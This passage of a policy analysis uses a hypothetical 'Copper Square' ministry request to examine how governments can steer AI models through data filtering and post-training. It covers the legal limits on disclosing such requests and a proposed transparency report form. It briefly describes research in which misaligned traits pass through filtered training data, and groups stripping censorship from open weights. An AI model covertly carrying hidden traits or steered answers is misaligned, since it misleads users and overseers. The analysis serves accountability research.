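Some of the filtered models' answers were fluent but false. One described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. A user who asked such a model about Copper Square might get an invented story instead of a refusal, and so have no sign that anything was missing.

These experiments removed whole fields of knowledge, whereas the ministry's request concerns one event. A filter for one event would delete far less text and probably do less damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects. But it might work less well, because people mention events in passing, under other names and in many languages. If the developer deleted only the documents that use the word "massacre", the government's accounts would remain, so the model would learn about the event mainly from them.

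Even after removal, a model can still use a passage about the deleted subject if the prompt includes it, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. A chatbot that searches the web could find an article about Copper Square and repeat the word "massacre". To satisfy the ministry, the developer might have to add a filter or sample answers as well.

Post-training tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it, so outsiders have a better chance of noticing the influence. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered all 32 English questions on sensitive Chinese topics accurately and in detail, but when asked in Chinese, it refused to discuss the Tiananmen killings, censorship and Hong Kong. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) similarly concludes that post-training left the partisan associations inside Meta's Llama 3.1 intact. A tester who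 suspected the third method could ask about Copper Square in another language or in an unusual way, but after the fourth method, the model might no longer contain the information.

### Why there is no item to count

An entry in a platform's report lists posts or accounts. A developer that carries out a government request through post-training has no equivalent items to list. Users never see the sample answers used in training, and the altered answers do not exist when the developer grants the request, because nobody has asked the questions yet.

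The developer could estimate how many answers it changed. Suppose that people have a billion conversations a week with the model and that one in 10,000 of them mentions Copper Square. That makes 100,000 a week, or 5.2 million a year. Not all of these answers would have used the word "massacre", so the developer puts the same sample of questions to the old and new versions. If the word appears in 60% of the old answers and 5% of the new ones, the number of changed answers per year is roughly

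5.2 million × (0.60 − 0.05) ≈ 2.9 million.

So a single letter from a ministry could change millions of answers. That estimate leaves out any changes to answers on other subjects, because the developer would not know which other questions to test.

Comparing a model before and after training may also overstate the effect of a government's request. A round of post-training combines many changes, and a different one might have made the model more cautious about all violent events. Bladon and Bent, working outside Alibaba, faced this problem when they found that Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China after post-training but not before. Their comparison covers all the changes Alibaba made between the two versions, so it cannot show which training examples were responsible.

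Influence on training is also harder to report because its effects are harder to confine to one country. Social media companies often respond to a national demand by withholding the post in that country only, which the Oversight Board describes as a less restrictive way to comply. A chatbot developer can do the same with an output filter. But a change to the weights affects every country where the model is used, so a student in Canada would also read about the Copper Square "incident". The developer could avoid this by keeping a separately trained copy for one country, but would then have to pay to test and update two models. Even for the Emirati version, OpenAI chose fine-tuning over full retraining to cut costs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*.

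The change also reaches products that other firms build on the model. *Inherited Weights* (2026) points out that these products inherit the original model's knowledge and associations, even under a new label. A company selling a homework app could truthfully report that no government had contacted it, while its app repeated the ministry's preferred word to schoolchildren.

Even a developer that looks for the change in its training data may miss it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and deleted every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could make another model misaligned. If the developer later trains a smaller model on the altered model's output, some of the change might carry over even if none of the text mentions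 Copper Square.

### Changes that nobody requested

In another version of the example, the country's parliament makes it a crime to call Copper Square a massacre, or a court fines a rival company for doing so. The ministry never writes to the developer, but the developer's lawyers get nervous and its staff add the same sample answers. This is anticipatory compliance, in which a developer acts on a law or an expected complaint before any official contacts it. The model changes just as much, but the developer has no request to report.

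Some governments rely on companies to censor on their behalf. Pan and Xu describe Chinese censorship as delegated enforcement, in which companies police content and the regulator can fine or close those that fail. Under China's rules for generative AI, 238 services completed the official filing in 2024. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the regulator expects each developer to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. China's published standard requires only at least 2,000 and 500. Because developers write the questions themselves, they have to work out in advance what officials would object to.

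Anticipatory compliance can also affect users in other countries. Ball and Hackemann warn that a developer might apply the strictest country's rules to all its users, because training a separate version for each region is expensive and technically complex. Users elsewhere would then face restrictions that their own governments never wanted and that no government asked the developer to extend to them.

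This makes a low count of requests hard to interpret. Suppose one company changes its model as soon as the Copper Square law passes and never hears from the ministry. A second company waits, receives five letters and refuses four. In a table of requests, the second company appears more influenced by the government, although it has resisted more.

A company can still record some of these decisions. If a lawyer's memo cites the new law and a manager approves the sample answers, the change has a date, a reason and a responsible person. Such records would be useful because American agencies may already ask vendors about changes made to comply with other governments' regulation. But if an employee avoids mentioning Copper Square because the subject seems likely to cause trouble, and tells no one, the company has no decision to record.

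### Models that anyone can retrain

When a developer releases a model's weights for download, other people can reverse what the developer did. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), some groups trained R1 on factual answers to the questions it had avoided, and others edited or removed the parameters most associated with censorship. The resulting models answered more political questions and largely kept their other abilities.

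How easily others can reverse such a change depends on how the developer made it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo safeguards added after pre-training. Their filtered models, which were pre-trained without text on a particular subject, resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about that subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training. Their one-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model that had only been filtered. Volunteers could probably restore the word "massacre" quickly if the developer had only added sample answers. If the developer had deleted the documents, volunteers would first have to collect the missing text,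 though they would need far less for one event than for all of medicine.

However, the original developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It could release a corrected model, but firms that had built products on the old one might never switch.

Open weights also let the ministry bypass the developer. It could download the model and train its own national version, or ask a local company to do so. The original developer would then have no request to report, and the public would depend on the ministry or the local company for information. But if both versions were available, outsiders could compare them, which would give much stronger evidence than they can get from a closed model.

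### What a developer can still record

Most of these difficulties prevent a developer from counting items, but it can still count requests. The ministry's letter about Copper Square is one request, with a sender, a date and a stated aim, and the developer's reply is one decision. The developer can log both, along with the method it chose and the first version of the model affected, even if it never learns how many answers changed. It can also note that the change applies worldwide and pass this information on to firms that build on its model. Mixing many changes in one training run is a problem mainly if the developer tries to reconstruct its reasons later instead of recording them when it adds the sample answers.

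Unintended spread is harder to report because it may appear in subjects that nobody thought to test. The developer can report which subjects it tested and what it found, but it cannot reliably estimate the total effect.

Counting government requests can capture some influence on training, but it misses influence that involved no request. If the developer was responding to a law, it can count its own decisions instead. But if its staff avoided the subject out of habit, or the model learned the official version from censored text, there may be no decision to count either.

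## When can the law require such reports, and when does it forbid them?

A developer that has logged a ministry's letter may not be free to publish it. American law imposes strict secrecy on some demands for user data, and Indian law does the same for orders to block content. Lawmakers wrote these rules before chatbots were common, so it is not obvious whether they cover a request to change a model's answers.

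### Secret demands in the United States

The FBI can send a company a national security letter, which demands basic records about a customer without a judge's approval. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) gives the government further powers, including some to obtain the content of messages. The FBI can forbid a company to reveal a letter if an official certifies that disclosure might harm national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. Companies must usually keep FISA demands secret too.

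Since the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, companies have been allowed to publish rough totals, in bands, of the national security demands they receive. A company that reports national security letters and FISA demands separately must use bands of 500 or 1,000. If it combines them in one figure, it can use bands of 250, or bands of 100 if it also publishes only once a year. This is why Anthropic reports "0 to 99" for 2024. The lowest band always starts at zero, so a company that received no demands reports the same band as one that received 80.

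Twitter wanted to publish exact figures for the second half of 2013, including any zeros. The FBI said in 2014 that the numbers were classified, and Twitter sued. In March 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government in *Twitter v. Garland*. The judges applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires speech restrictions to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. After reading classified evidence, they accepted that exact figures could help foreign adversaries work out where the government was conducting surveillance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

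The ruling matters for counts of user-data requests, but national security letters and FISA demands only let officials obtain information, not decide whether a model calls Copper Square a massacre. An official who wanted to decide that would have to use another power or simply ask, and the bands would not apply. The government could still try to keep such a request secret by classifying it or putting it in a confidential contract. If it classified the request, the deference the judges showed in Twitter's case would probably help the government.

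### India's confidentiality rule and the Sahyog case

Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the government order companies to block content for reasons such as national security and public order. Rule 16 of the 2009 rules on blocking requires "strict confidentiality" about the requests, the complaints and the action taken. Practice has varied. Twitter sent Lumen the January 2023 order about the BBC documentary, but a year later the company, by then called X, said the law prevented it from publishing another order.

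Section 69A covers information "generated" in any computer resource, as well as information stored or hosted there. A chatbot's answer is arguably generated information, so an order to block particular answers could fall under the section and its secrecy rule. An order to avoid a subject in future fits the section less well.

X has fought this secrecy in court. Headlines on Bar and Bench's *X Corp* page show that the Karnataka High Court asked in 2023 whether the government could withhold its reasons for blocking. In 2024, the government argued that X had no right to see the documents of the committee that reviews blocking orders.

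X's 2025 case instead concerned the Sahyog portal, through which officials send removal notices to platforms. These notices rely on Section 79, under which a platform that ignores one can lose its protection from liability for users' posts. X argued that officials were using the portal to avoid the safeguards in Section 69A. The court dismissed the challenge on 24 September 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *Social media can't be left in a state of anarchic freedom*.

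JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) explains that, under the judgment, X could not rely on Article 19 of India's constitution, which protects free speech, because Article 19 covers only Indian citizens and X is an American company. JURIST finds the dismissal of X's challenge weakly reasoned, since the constitution's guarantee of equality does apply to foreign companies. If the point about Article 19 stands, foreign AI companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic would have trouble challenging an Indian secrecy order on free-speech grounds.

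X appealed on 14 November 2025 (Plumber, 2025, *X Corp Moves Karnataka High Court In Appeal Against Ruling*). On 10 March 2026, in the latest publicly reported step, the court asked the national government to respond (The South First, 2026, *Karnataka HC seeks Union government's response on X Corp's petition*).

Rule 16 is part of the Section 69A procedure, so on its wording it doesn't cover Sahyog notices. It also doesn't seem to cover the ministry's January 2026 notice about Grok's sexualised images, which relied on platforms' general duties. X could therefore probably have published that notice, which was the Indian demand closest to a behaviour request.

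| Source of secrecy | What it mainly hides | Could it hide a behaviour request? |
|---|---|---|
| US national security letters and FISA demands | User-data requests | No, as officials cannot use them to change answers |
| India's Rule 16 | Orders to block content | Possibly, if officials order a company to block particular answers |
| Classification by a government | Anything that officials can justify as a security secret | Yes |
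| Confidentiality clause in a government contract | Whatever the two sides agree | Yes |

The last row may matter most in practice. A law can override a confidentiality clause in a private contract. But if the contract is with a foreign state whose courts enforce the clause, an American or European disclosure law would put the company in a difficult position.

### What American law can make a company say

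In the United States, the First Amendment protects a company's right not to speak as well as its right to speak, so courts usually scrutinize laws that make companies publish information. Some commercial disclosures face an easier test from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer whose advertisement did not mention that clients who lost might still owe costs. Under that test, the state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome.

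In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the easier test to a California law that made certain pregnancy clinics advertise the state's free or low-cost abortions, because the notice was not about the clinics' own services and abortion was a controversial subject.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* is the closest precedent for a law on AI answers. A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation and foreign political interference. In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. It made companies describe their views on controversial subjects in terms chosen by the state. The judges did not think this was ordinary commercial speech, so they applied strict scrutiny, which the requirement was unlikely to survive.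 California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce it.

The court did not rule that transparency reports are unconstitutional. A legislature might impose either of two duties on the developer in the Copper Square example. The first would require the developer to disclose that an information ministry wrote to it in March asking it to remove the word "massacre", and that it agreed and retrained its model. The second would require it to define "political bias" and explain how it decides which accounts of a massacre are fair. The second duty is much closer to the law that failed, because the developer would have to state an editorial policy rather than report who made a request, when, and what it decided.

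A court could still strike down the first duty because of its wording. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. struck down a rule that required some manufacturers to say that their products had "not been found" to be free of minerals that finance war in central Africa. The judges objected to making a company condemn itself. A law that required a developer to announce "our model is censored" would have the same problem. Requiring a count of letters from a ministry would avoid it, though a company might still argue that the subject is controversial.

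Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American groups that campaign on digital rights, make a related argument that the state may be able to require developers to publish system prompts, because the text already exists and the developer doesn't have to take a side or write anything new. A ministry's letter also already exists, and the opinions in it are the ministry's. But the groups warn that the scope of the *Zauderer* test is unsettled, and no court has ruled on a duty to report requests about AI answers.

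The Oversight Board proposes that companies explain their responses as well as disclose them, which goes beyond reporting facts. Requiring a brief reason, such as "We refused because the request had no legal basis," would be fairly easy to defend, but requiring an essay on why the company found one government's demand legitimate and another's illegitimate would be harder. Compulsory notices to users also raise a practical problem. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court told lower courts to ask whether making platforms explain each removal would unduly burden their speech. The burden could be greater for chatbots, because a chatbot gives far more answers than a platform removes posts.

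### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

A pending case over California's AB 2013 will show how far a state can go in requiring disclosures about AI training. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

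xAI sued in December 2025, and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint, which Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes. It argued that datasets are valuable because nobody else knows what is in them. It also made free-speech and other constitutional claims. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that Bernal did not find the law constitutional, only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

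xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the same court that had ruled for X. California's reply, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), was that facts which help consumers choose between models are "classic commercial speech". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its own brief in favour of transparency, which argues that large developers control what the public can know about their systems. xAI made its case to the judges on 18 November, and they had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

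If California wins, a law requiring companies to disclose facts about government requests will look much safer. If xAI wins, the effect on such a law will depend on the court's reasoning. A ruling based on trade secrets would threaten requirements to report training methods in detail, but probably not requirements to publish a ministry's letter, which contains little that competitors could use. A ruling that facts about training are not commercial speech would threaten both kinds of requirement.

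AB 2013 requires developers to say whether they cleaned or modified their training data, and for what purpose, but not whether a government was involved. A developer that had deleted every document about the Copper Square massacre would have to report the change, but because the law requires only a high-level summary, it might be able to say just that it had removed "unsuitable text".

### What newer AI laws require

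The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require developers to publish or report some information, but none requires them to report government requests.

The EU's law comes nearest to requiring such reports. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the official template calls for most of them to list the web domains from which they collected the most text. Readers could check the list for state media, but they would miss a great deal, since most of the state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues found was on other sites. Readers also couldn't tell from the list whether an official had asked for anything.

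SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, address catastrophic risks by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents. Neither law's definition of a safety incident covers a model that stops criticising a king without users being told. A developer could comply with all three laws without disclosing a ministry's letter requesting such a change.

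### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, suggested another route on 1 July 2026, when it proposed a policy statement about companies that secretly steer their models toward ideological goals (FTC, 2026). The vote was 2–0, and the public had until 31 July to comment. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is still listed as a proposal with no effective date, and no final version seems to have followed.

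Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, including leaving out information that would matter to a reasonable consumer. The FTC argues that AI companies have led consumers to expect truthful and accurate outputs, so a company that steers its model toward some other objective probably deceives them unless it says so clearly. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the notice must be more visible and persistent the further the model departs from what users expect.

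The statement can be read as a disclosure rule. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says it emphasises disclosure rather than prohibiting conduct. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees with the FTC that AI products have no exemption from Section 5. A developer that advertised its model as objective after retraining it for a ministry would be an obvious target for enforcement.

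The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, asks the FTC in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) to treat hidden influence by hostile states as a material omission, and to make companies label answers that rely heavily on those states' media. FDD also suggests that developers who advertise accuracy should keep records of their main data sources to support the claim.

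A label of this kind states where information came from, so it should be easier to defend in court than a required statement of ideology. It would work best when a chatbot searches the web and cites a state outlet. It would be harder to apply to pre-training text, because the developer usually can't tell which documents influenced an answer. FDD's proposal also covers only "adversarial" governments, so requests from allies or the U.S. government could go undisclosed.

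On the other reading, the proposal is itself government pressure on what models say. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the FTC's examples of distortion include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'", which are goals of only one side in American politics. The FTC's view is that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses could break the law, according to *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026). The agency also argues that Section 5 overrides conflicting state laws, and names Colorado's AI law as an example.

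The three groups say the disclosure option doesn't solve this. The company would have to declare that it puts ideology before accuracy, which is a statement of belief rather than a fact about its product. The FTC admits that the line around bias "may be difficult to draw", so no developer could be sure it was on the right side of it. An investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. The groups also suspect selective enforcement, because the FTC took no action against xAI after several episodes in which Grok's answers were visibly steered.

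The FTC's proposed policy statement has little formal force. BCLP calls policy statements the agency's least binding tool and notes that all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts this speculation with the Oversight Board's data on refusals to criticise repressive governments.

Both readings can be right, because the text gives companies the option of disclosure but the incentives favour changing the model. Few companies would announce on their chatbot that it sacrifices accuracy to ideology. Retraining the model to suit the FTC would draw less attention and probably cost less. If a developer did that, it would have changed its model under government pressure, and nothing in the proposal clearly requires it to say so.

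### What courts have settled about informal pressure

American officials may criticise companies and try to persuade them, but they may not use threats to make a private company suppress speech for them, as the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (May 2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had told an insurer she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it stopped working with gun groups. The Court held that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion. Relevant factors include the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

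Such a case can still fail. After the case against Vullo returned to the lower court, that court granted her immunity in 2025 because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024) shows a bigger obstacle to suing over government pressure. Two states and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressured platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no right to sue, because they could not link particular restrictions to particular officials or show that the same thing was likely to happen to them again. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had started before many of the officials' contacts with them. The Court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

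A chatbot user would find this even harder. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* at least knew which of their posts had been removed. Someone whose chatbot declines to write a flyer doesn't know whether any official was involved, and outside tests can't reveal it. The company knows and could sue under *Vullo*, but it may prefer to stay on good terms with the regulator. Neither ruling requires anyone to disclose contact with officials, and neither covers pressure from a foreign government.

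### Making governments disclose their contacts

The JAWBONE Act, a bill now before the Senate, would put part of the reporting duty on officials. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* cites the difficulty of uncovering private communications between officials and companies as one reason for the bill.

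The bill would let people sue an agency or official for coercion even if the attempted censorship failed, which would remove part of the obstacle in *Murthy*. It would also create a portal where the government reports its communications about platforms' content decisions, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026). The sponsors say agencies would have to submit "certain communications with companies" to Congress (Reason, 2026). The companies covered include AI providers, according to Ground News' *Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden Try to Fight Censorship*.

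The portal would record contacts as they happen, whereas the Oversight Board's freedom of information requests could only find what agencies had already chosen to file. It would also include telephone calls that the company never logged. But officials would be reporting on themselves, and one who had just threatened a company would have a strong reason to describe the call as routine or not report it. A portal designed for platforms' "content decisions" might also leave out suggestions about training data unless the final text explicitly includes them.

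Congress does not appear to have voted on the bill. Roll Call notes that two Republican senators, Eric Schmitt and Rand Paul, have tried before. Paul's Free Speech Protection Act would have made agencies publish regular reports of their communications with online platforms, but it did not become law.

Congress can also demand the records from companies. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration to find out whether it had pushed them to censor lawful speech through AI. The companies had about two weeks to respond.

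The request was broader than any transparency report because it asked for the messages themselves, whether or not there was a formal order. But the documents were to go to the committee, whose majority could choose what to publish. The letters asked about a Democratic administration that had already left office. xAI did not receive a letter, and its owner was then working for the new administration.

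## Should developers report government requests, and what would a workable report contain?

The main AI laws do not require a developer to publish a ministry's letter, so the case for publishing it has to rest on the good this would do. The argument has five premises:

1. Users can't tell from an answer whether a government influenced it.
2. Outside tests can find a suspicious pattern, but they can't show who wanted it.
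3. The developer usually has a record of the request, and nobody else is likely to release one.
4. Once a request is public, courts, voters and customers can respond to it.
5. The benefits of reporting outweigh its costs and risks.

The claims about users and outside tests are well supported for influence on training but weaker for filters, because outsiders have sometimes seen a chatbot write an answer and then withdraw it.

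None of the 16 agencies that the Oversight Board approached released anything about their contacts with AI companies, and Asare-Kyei notes that the companies' own reports contain almost nothing about the substance of government requests. This leaves the developer as the most likely source of this information, but it may not have a record. When a minister phones, the developer has a record only if the employee who took the call wrote it down. The argument therefore supports a duty to keep records at least as strongly as a duty to publish them.

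Whether people could act on a report depends on who they are. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* failed partly because they could not link particular restrictions to particular officials, and a dated entry naming the ministry and the resulting change would supply part of that link. A school choosing a homework app could pick one built on another model. Voters can punish a ministry only where it answers to them, so in an autocracy most of the people who could use the information would live abroad. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) makes a similarly modest case for platform reports. Platforms have an incentive to comply with governments to keep access to their markets. Reports can't remove that incentive, but they can create public pressure against complying.

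### Whether reporting would do more harm than good

Officials who expect a company to publish their letters may telephone instead, which would defeat a report that covered only formal orders. If the report also covers calls and meetings, officials gain much less by switching. The company can also tell every caller that it considers only written requests that cite a law, so an official who won't write has nothing to enforce. Freedom House, in its *Policy Recommendations*, already asks companies to use every legal channel to challenge abusive removal requests, "whether official or informal". These measures fail when both sides want secrecy. A company that hopes for a government contract may willingly act on an official's hint and record nothing, and then only an auditor or a whistleblower could expose it.

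Publication may also encourage other governments to make similar requests, for example after they read that one ministry got a massacre renamed. The platforms' record doesn't rule this out, since requests to Google rose steeply while it was publishing its figures. Publishing refusals alongside agreements should help, because other governments would also read about the demands that failed. Stating the legal basis for each request helps too, since a government with no comparable law could not rely on the example.

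The danger to local staff is more serious, because a government that resents an entry may arrest the people it can reach. The Global Network Initiative asks senior managers to oversee the risks of government intervention while protecting the "safety and liberty of personnel". A developer can publish from its headquarters, leave out employees' names, and delay an entry until the people at risk are safe. But someone should review each delay at fixed intervals, because otherwise any government could obtain permanent secrecy by threatening the staff.

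Some contact with officials is useful, and a reporting duty might discourage it. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes an American case in which investigators sought the identity of a ChatGPT user, based on prompts the user had shared with an undercover officer. The request concerned child safety, was suitably narrow and helped solve the case. But OpenAI already counts user-data requests like this one, so a new report on behaviour requests would not affect them.

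The objection is stronger when officials want a change to the model. A security agency that discovers a way around a model's safeguards needs the developer to fix it before criminals learn of it. The developer could count that request in its next report and publish the details after the fix. If an agency sends dozens of such warnings, one entry could give the total and the number of fixes. An agency that asks for a chatbot to refuse to give instructions for abusing children has little to fear from publicity, though some officials might still hesitate. A company must also be able to recognise a political demand that officials have labelled "safety", which is one reason to follow the advice in the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, a summary for companies, and involve AI safety staff in assessing government demands.

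A short report could also mislead people into thinking that a model is free of government influence. This is the hardest objection to answer, because the report could be accurate. A Chinese developer could list no requests while following every national rule on training data, and any developer's model might have learned the official version of events from state media. Careful wording would help, as would a separate list of changes the developer made to comply with laws. Neither would cover what the model learned from censored text, so the report would have to say so wherever it gives a total.

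The last objection is cost. Bommasani and colleagues point out that platforms need substantial internal systems to produce their reports, and that some critics would rather platforms spent the money on reducing harm. Much of that work is counting very large numbers of posts in many countries. An AI developer would count letters, calls and meetings, and a small company might have none in a year. Testing is the expensive part, so small developers could keep a log and publish a one-page report every year, but test the model only when they agree to a request.

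### What existing proposals ask for

Bommasani and colleagues proposed that AI model developers publish regular transparency reports, as social media platforms do. They wanted developers to start while the industry was young, whereas platforms had started after public concern about surveillance and censorship. Good platform reports already follow three of the proposal's six design principles by collecting the information in one place, organising it around set questions and explaining its context. Platform reports generally lack the other three, which are contents chosen by someone other than the company, a common format, and a stated method for calculating each figure.

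The team based the report's contents on the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which cover far more than governments. Even the 2025 edition has no indicator devoted to government requests to change a model's answers.

Two older sets of standards cover such requests in more detail, but for social media. Fourteen organisations wrote the current version of the Santa Clara Principles, which set out what platforms should disclose about content moderation. Twelve large companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, had endorsed the first version. The second set is the indicators that one of the fourteen, Ranking Digital Rights, uses to score technology companies on free expression and privacy. *F5(a). Process for responding to government demands to restrict content or accounts* has seven questions about how a company handles demands, and *F6. Data about government demands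 to restrict for content and accounts* has ten about the figures it publishes. The group used the same indicators in 2025 as in 2022, according to its *Score changes since 2022*.

The table compares these standards with the two proposals written for AI.

| Field | Oversight Board (2026) | Global Network Initiative (2025) | Santa Clara Principles | Ranking Digital Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The jurisdiction, in the user notice | Company keeps records, with no set fields | The state body behind each request | Totals by country and by type of authority |
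| Legal basis | The restriction, in the user notice | Company assesses legality | Law or company rule, and which provision | The legal grounds on which the company may comply |
| Informal contact | Yes, in the user notice | A policy for demands that officials won't put in writing | Informal working relationships with state bodies | Number of unofficial demands the company knows of |
| Decision | Disclosed and explained | Published policy on responses, where possible | Acted on or not, and on what ground | Number of demands the company met |
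| Stage of the model | Training, fine-tuning, pre-release review, after release | All AI services, with no breakdown by stage | None | None |
| Text of the request | Not requested | Documented, but not necessarily published | "Details", but not the full text | Published or sent to a public archive |
| User notice | Yes | Case by case, where legal | Yes, naming the state body | Not part of these two indicators |
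| Frequency | Recurring | Not specified | Ideally every quarter | At least once a year |

The Oversight Board's proposal is the only one that separates the stages of a model's life, so it fits training best. It is less clear on informal pressure. In the summary of its study, the Board calls for a user notice when informal pressure has shaped an answer, but in its closing recommendations it mentions only legal restrictions. A developer that followed those recommendations could leave informal pressure, such as a phone call from a minister, undisclosed.

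Ranking Digital Rights has the most demanding standard of evidence, asking for the original demands and downloadable data. It also marks down companies that withhold a figure because the law forbids publication, which gives them a reason to lobby against that law. Low scores don't always change behaviour. In its 2025 index, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent improved more overall than any other companies but still disclosed nothing about government demands.

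Ranking Digital Rights drafted separate indicators for generative AI in its *Call for Feedback* (2023), but left out government demands because it thought its four existing indicators covered them well enough. Those indicators don't fit training well, because they count accounts and pieces of content. None of them covers which version of a model changed, or test results from before and after a government's request.

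### A reporting form

A workable form can take most of its fields from these proposals and add the ones they lack. The example below is entirely hypothetical. It uses the Copper Square request and assumes that the developer agreed to it and used post-training to comply.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requesting body | The country's information ministry |
| Date | Received 3 March, decided 20 March |
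| Legal basis | None cited |
| Channel | Letter to the local office, then one telephone call |
| What the ministry asked | That the model stop calling the Copper Square killings a massacre |
| Stage affected | Post-training, with 300 new sample answers |
| Decision | Agreed in full, to avoid losing access to the country's market |
| Countries and versions | All countries, from version 4.2 (2 May), including products that other firms build on it |
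| Test of the requested change | "Massacre" appeared in 60% of answers before and 5% after |
| Test for side effects | The model refused 14% of requests to criticise other governments before and 15% after, a difference that chance could explain |
| User notice | Added in version 4.2, and shown in 82% of test answers about Copper Square |
| Delay or redaction | No delay, but two local employees' names removed for their safety |

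A reader can learn a lot from this entry without seeing the model. The ministry cited no law, so its request probably fails the first condition of the human-rights test. The change affects every country, which raises the question of why the developer didn't use a filter in just one country instead. The developer's stated reason is commercial and takes up a single clause, since a long compulsory explanation would be harder to defend in an American court.

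The two tests require very different numbers of answers. By the sample-size formula given earlier, about 10 independent answers from each version are enough to detect a fall from 60% to 5%, though a careful tester would use more because the formula is rough for such small samples. Side effects tend to be much smaller. To detect a rise in refusals from 14% to 17%, the developer would need about 2,300 independent answers from each version. A report should therefore give the number of questions along with the result, because finding no side effects in 50 questions is weak evidence that there are none.

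The report must include the figure for user notices because a model trained to add a notice will sometimes omit it, unlike a filter. In this example, 18% of the test answers about Copper Square had no notice.

Developers also need a common rule for counting requests. The letter and the follow-up call count as one request because they seek the same change. If the ministry later asked the model to stop mentioning the soldiers, that would be a second request. Requests that the developer refuses also get an entry, with the fields about versions and tests left blank, so that readers can calculate how often the developer agrees.

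### Informal contact, changes without a request, and nil returns

A conversation should count as a government request if an official, or someone speaking for one, expresses a wish that the model give or avoid certain answers. The employee would write a short note within a few days, and the company would then ask the official to confirm the request in writing. If the official declines, the entry stays in the log with "no written request" in the channel field. The annual total should show these contacts separately so readers can see whether officials are moving from letters to calls.

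Public complaints are harder to classify because politicians criticise chatbots all the time. Missouri's attorney general, for example, wrote to AI companies about a chatbot's low ranking of Donald Trump. According to FIRE, an American free-speech group, he called the answer "objectively" wrong, but no lawsuit followed. A letter to the company should always count, but a speech or social media post should count only if the company replies to the official or changes the model because of it, as Google did after an Indian minister complained about Gemini.

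A report should list government contracts separately from government requests. The Santa Clara Principles ask platforms to disclose formal and informal working relationships with state bodies, and AI developers could do the same for agreements that affect their models' answers. For example, a developer would list a deal for a national version of its chatbot, or a sale under the American "woke AI" conditions, along with the terms about content and the models they apply to. This would show government influence that a company could otherwise describe as ordinary business.

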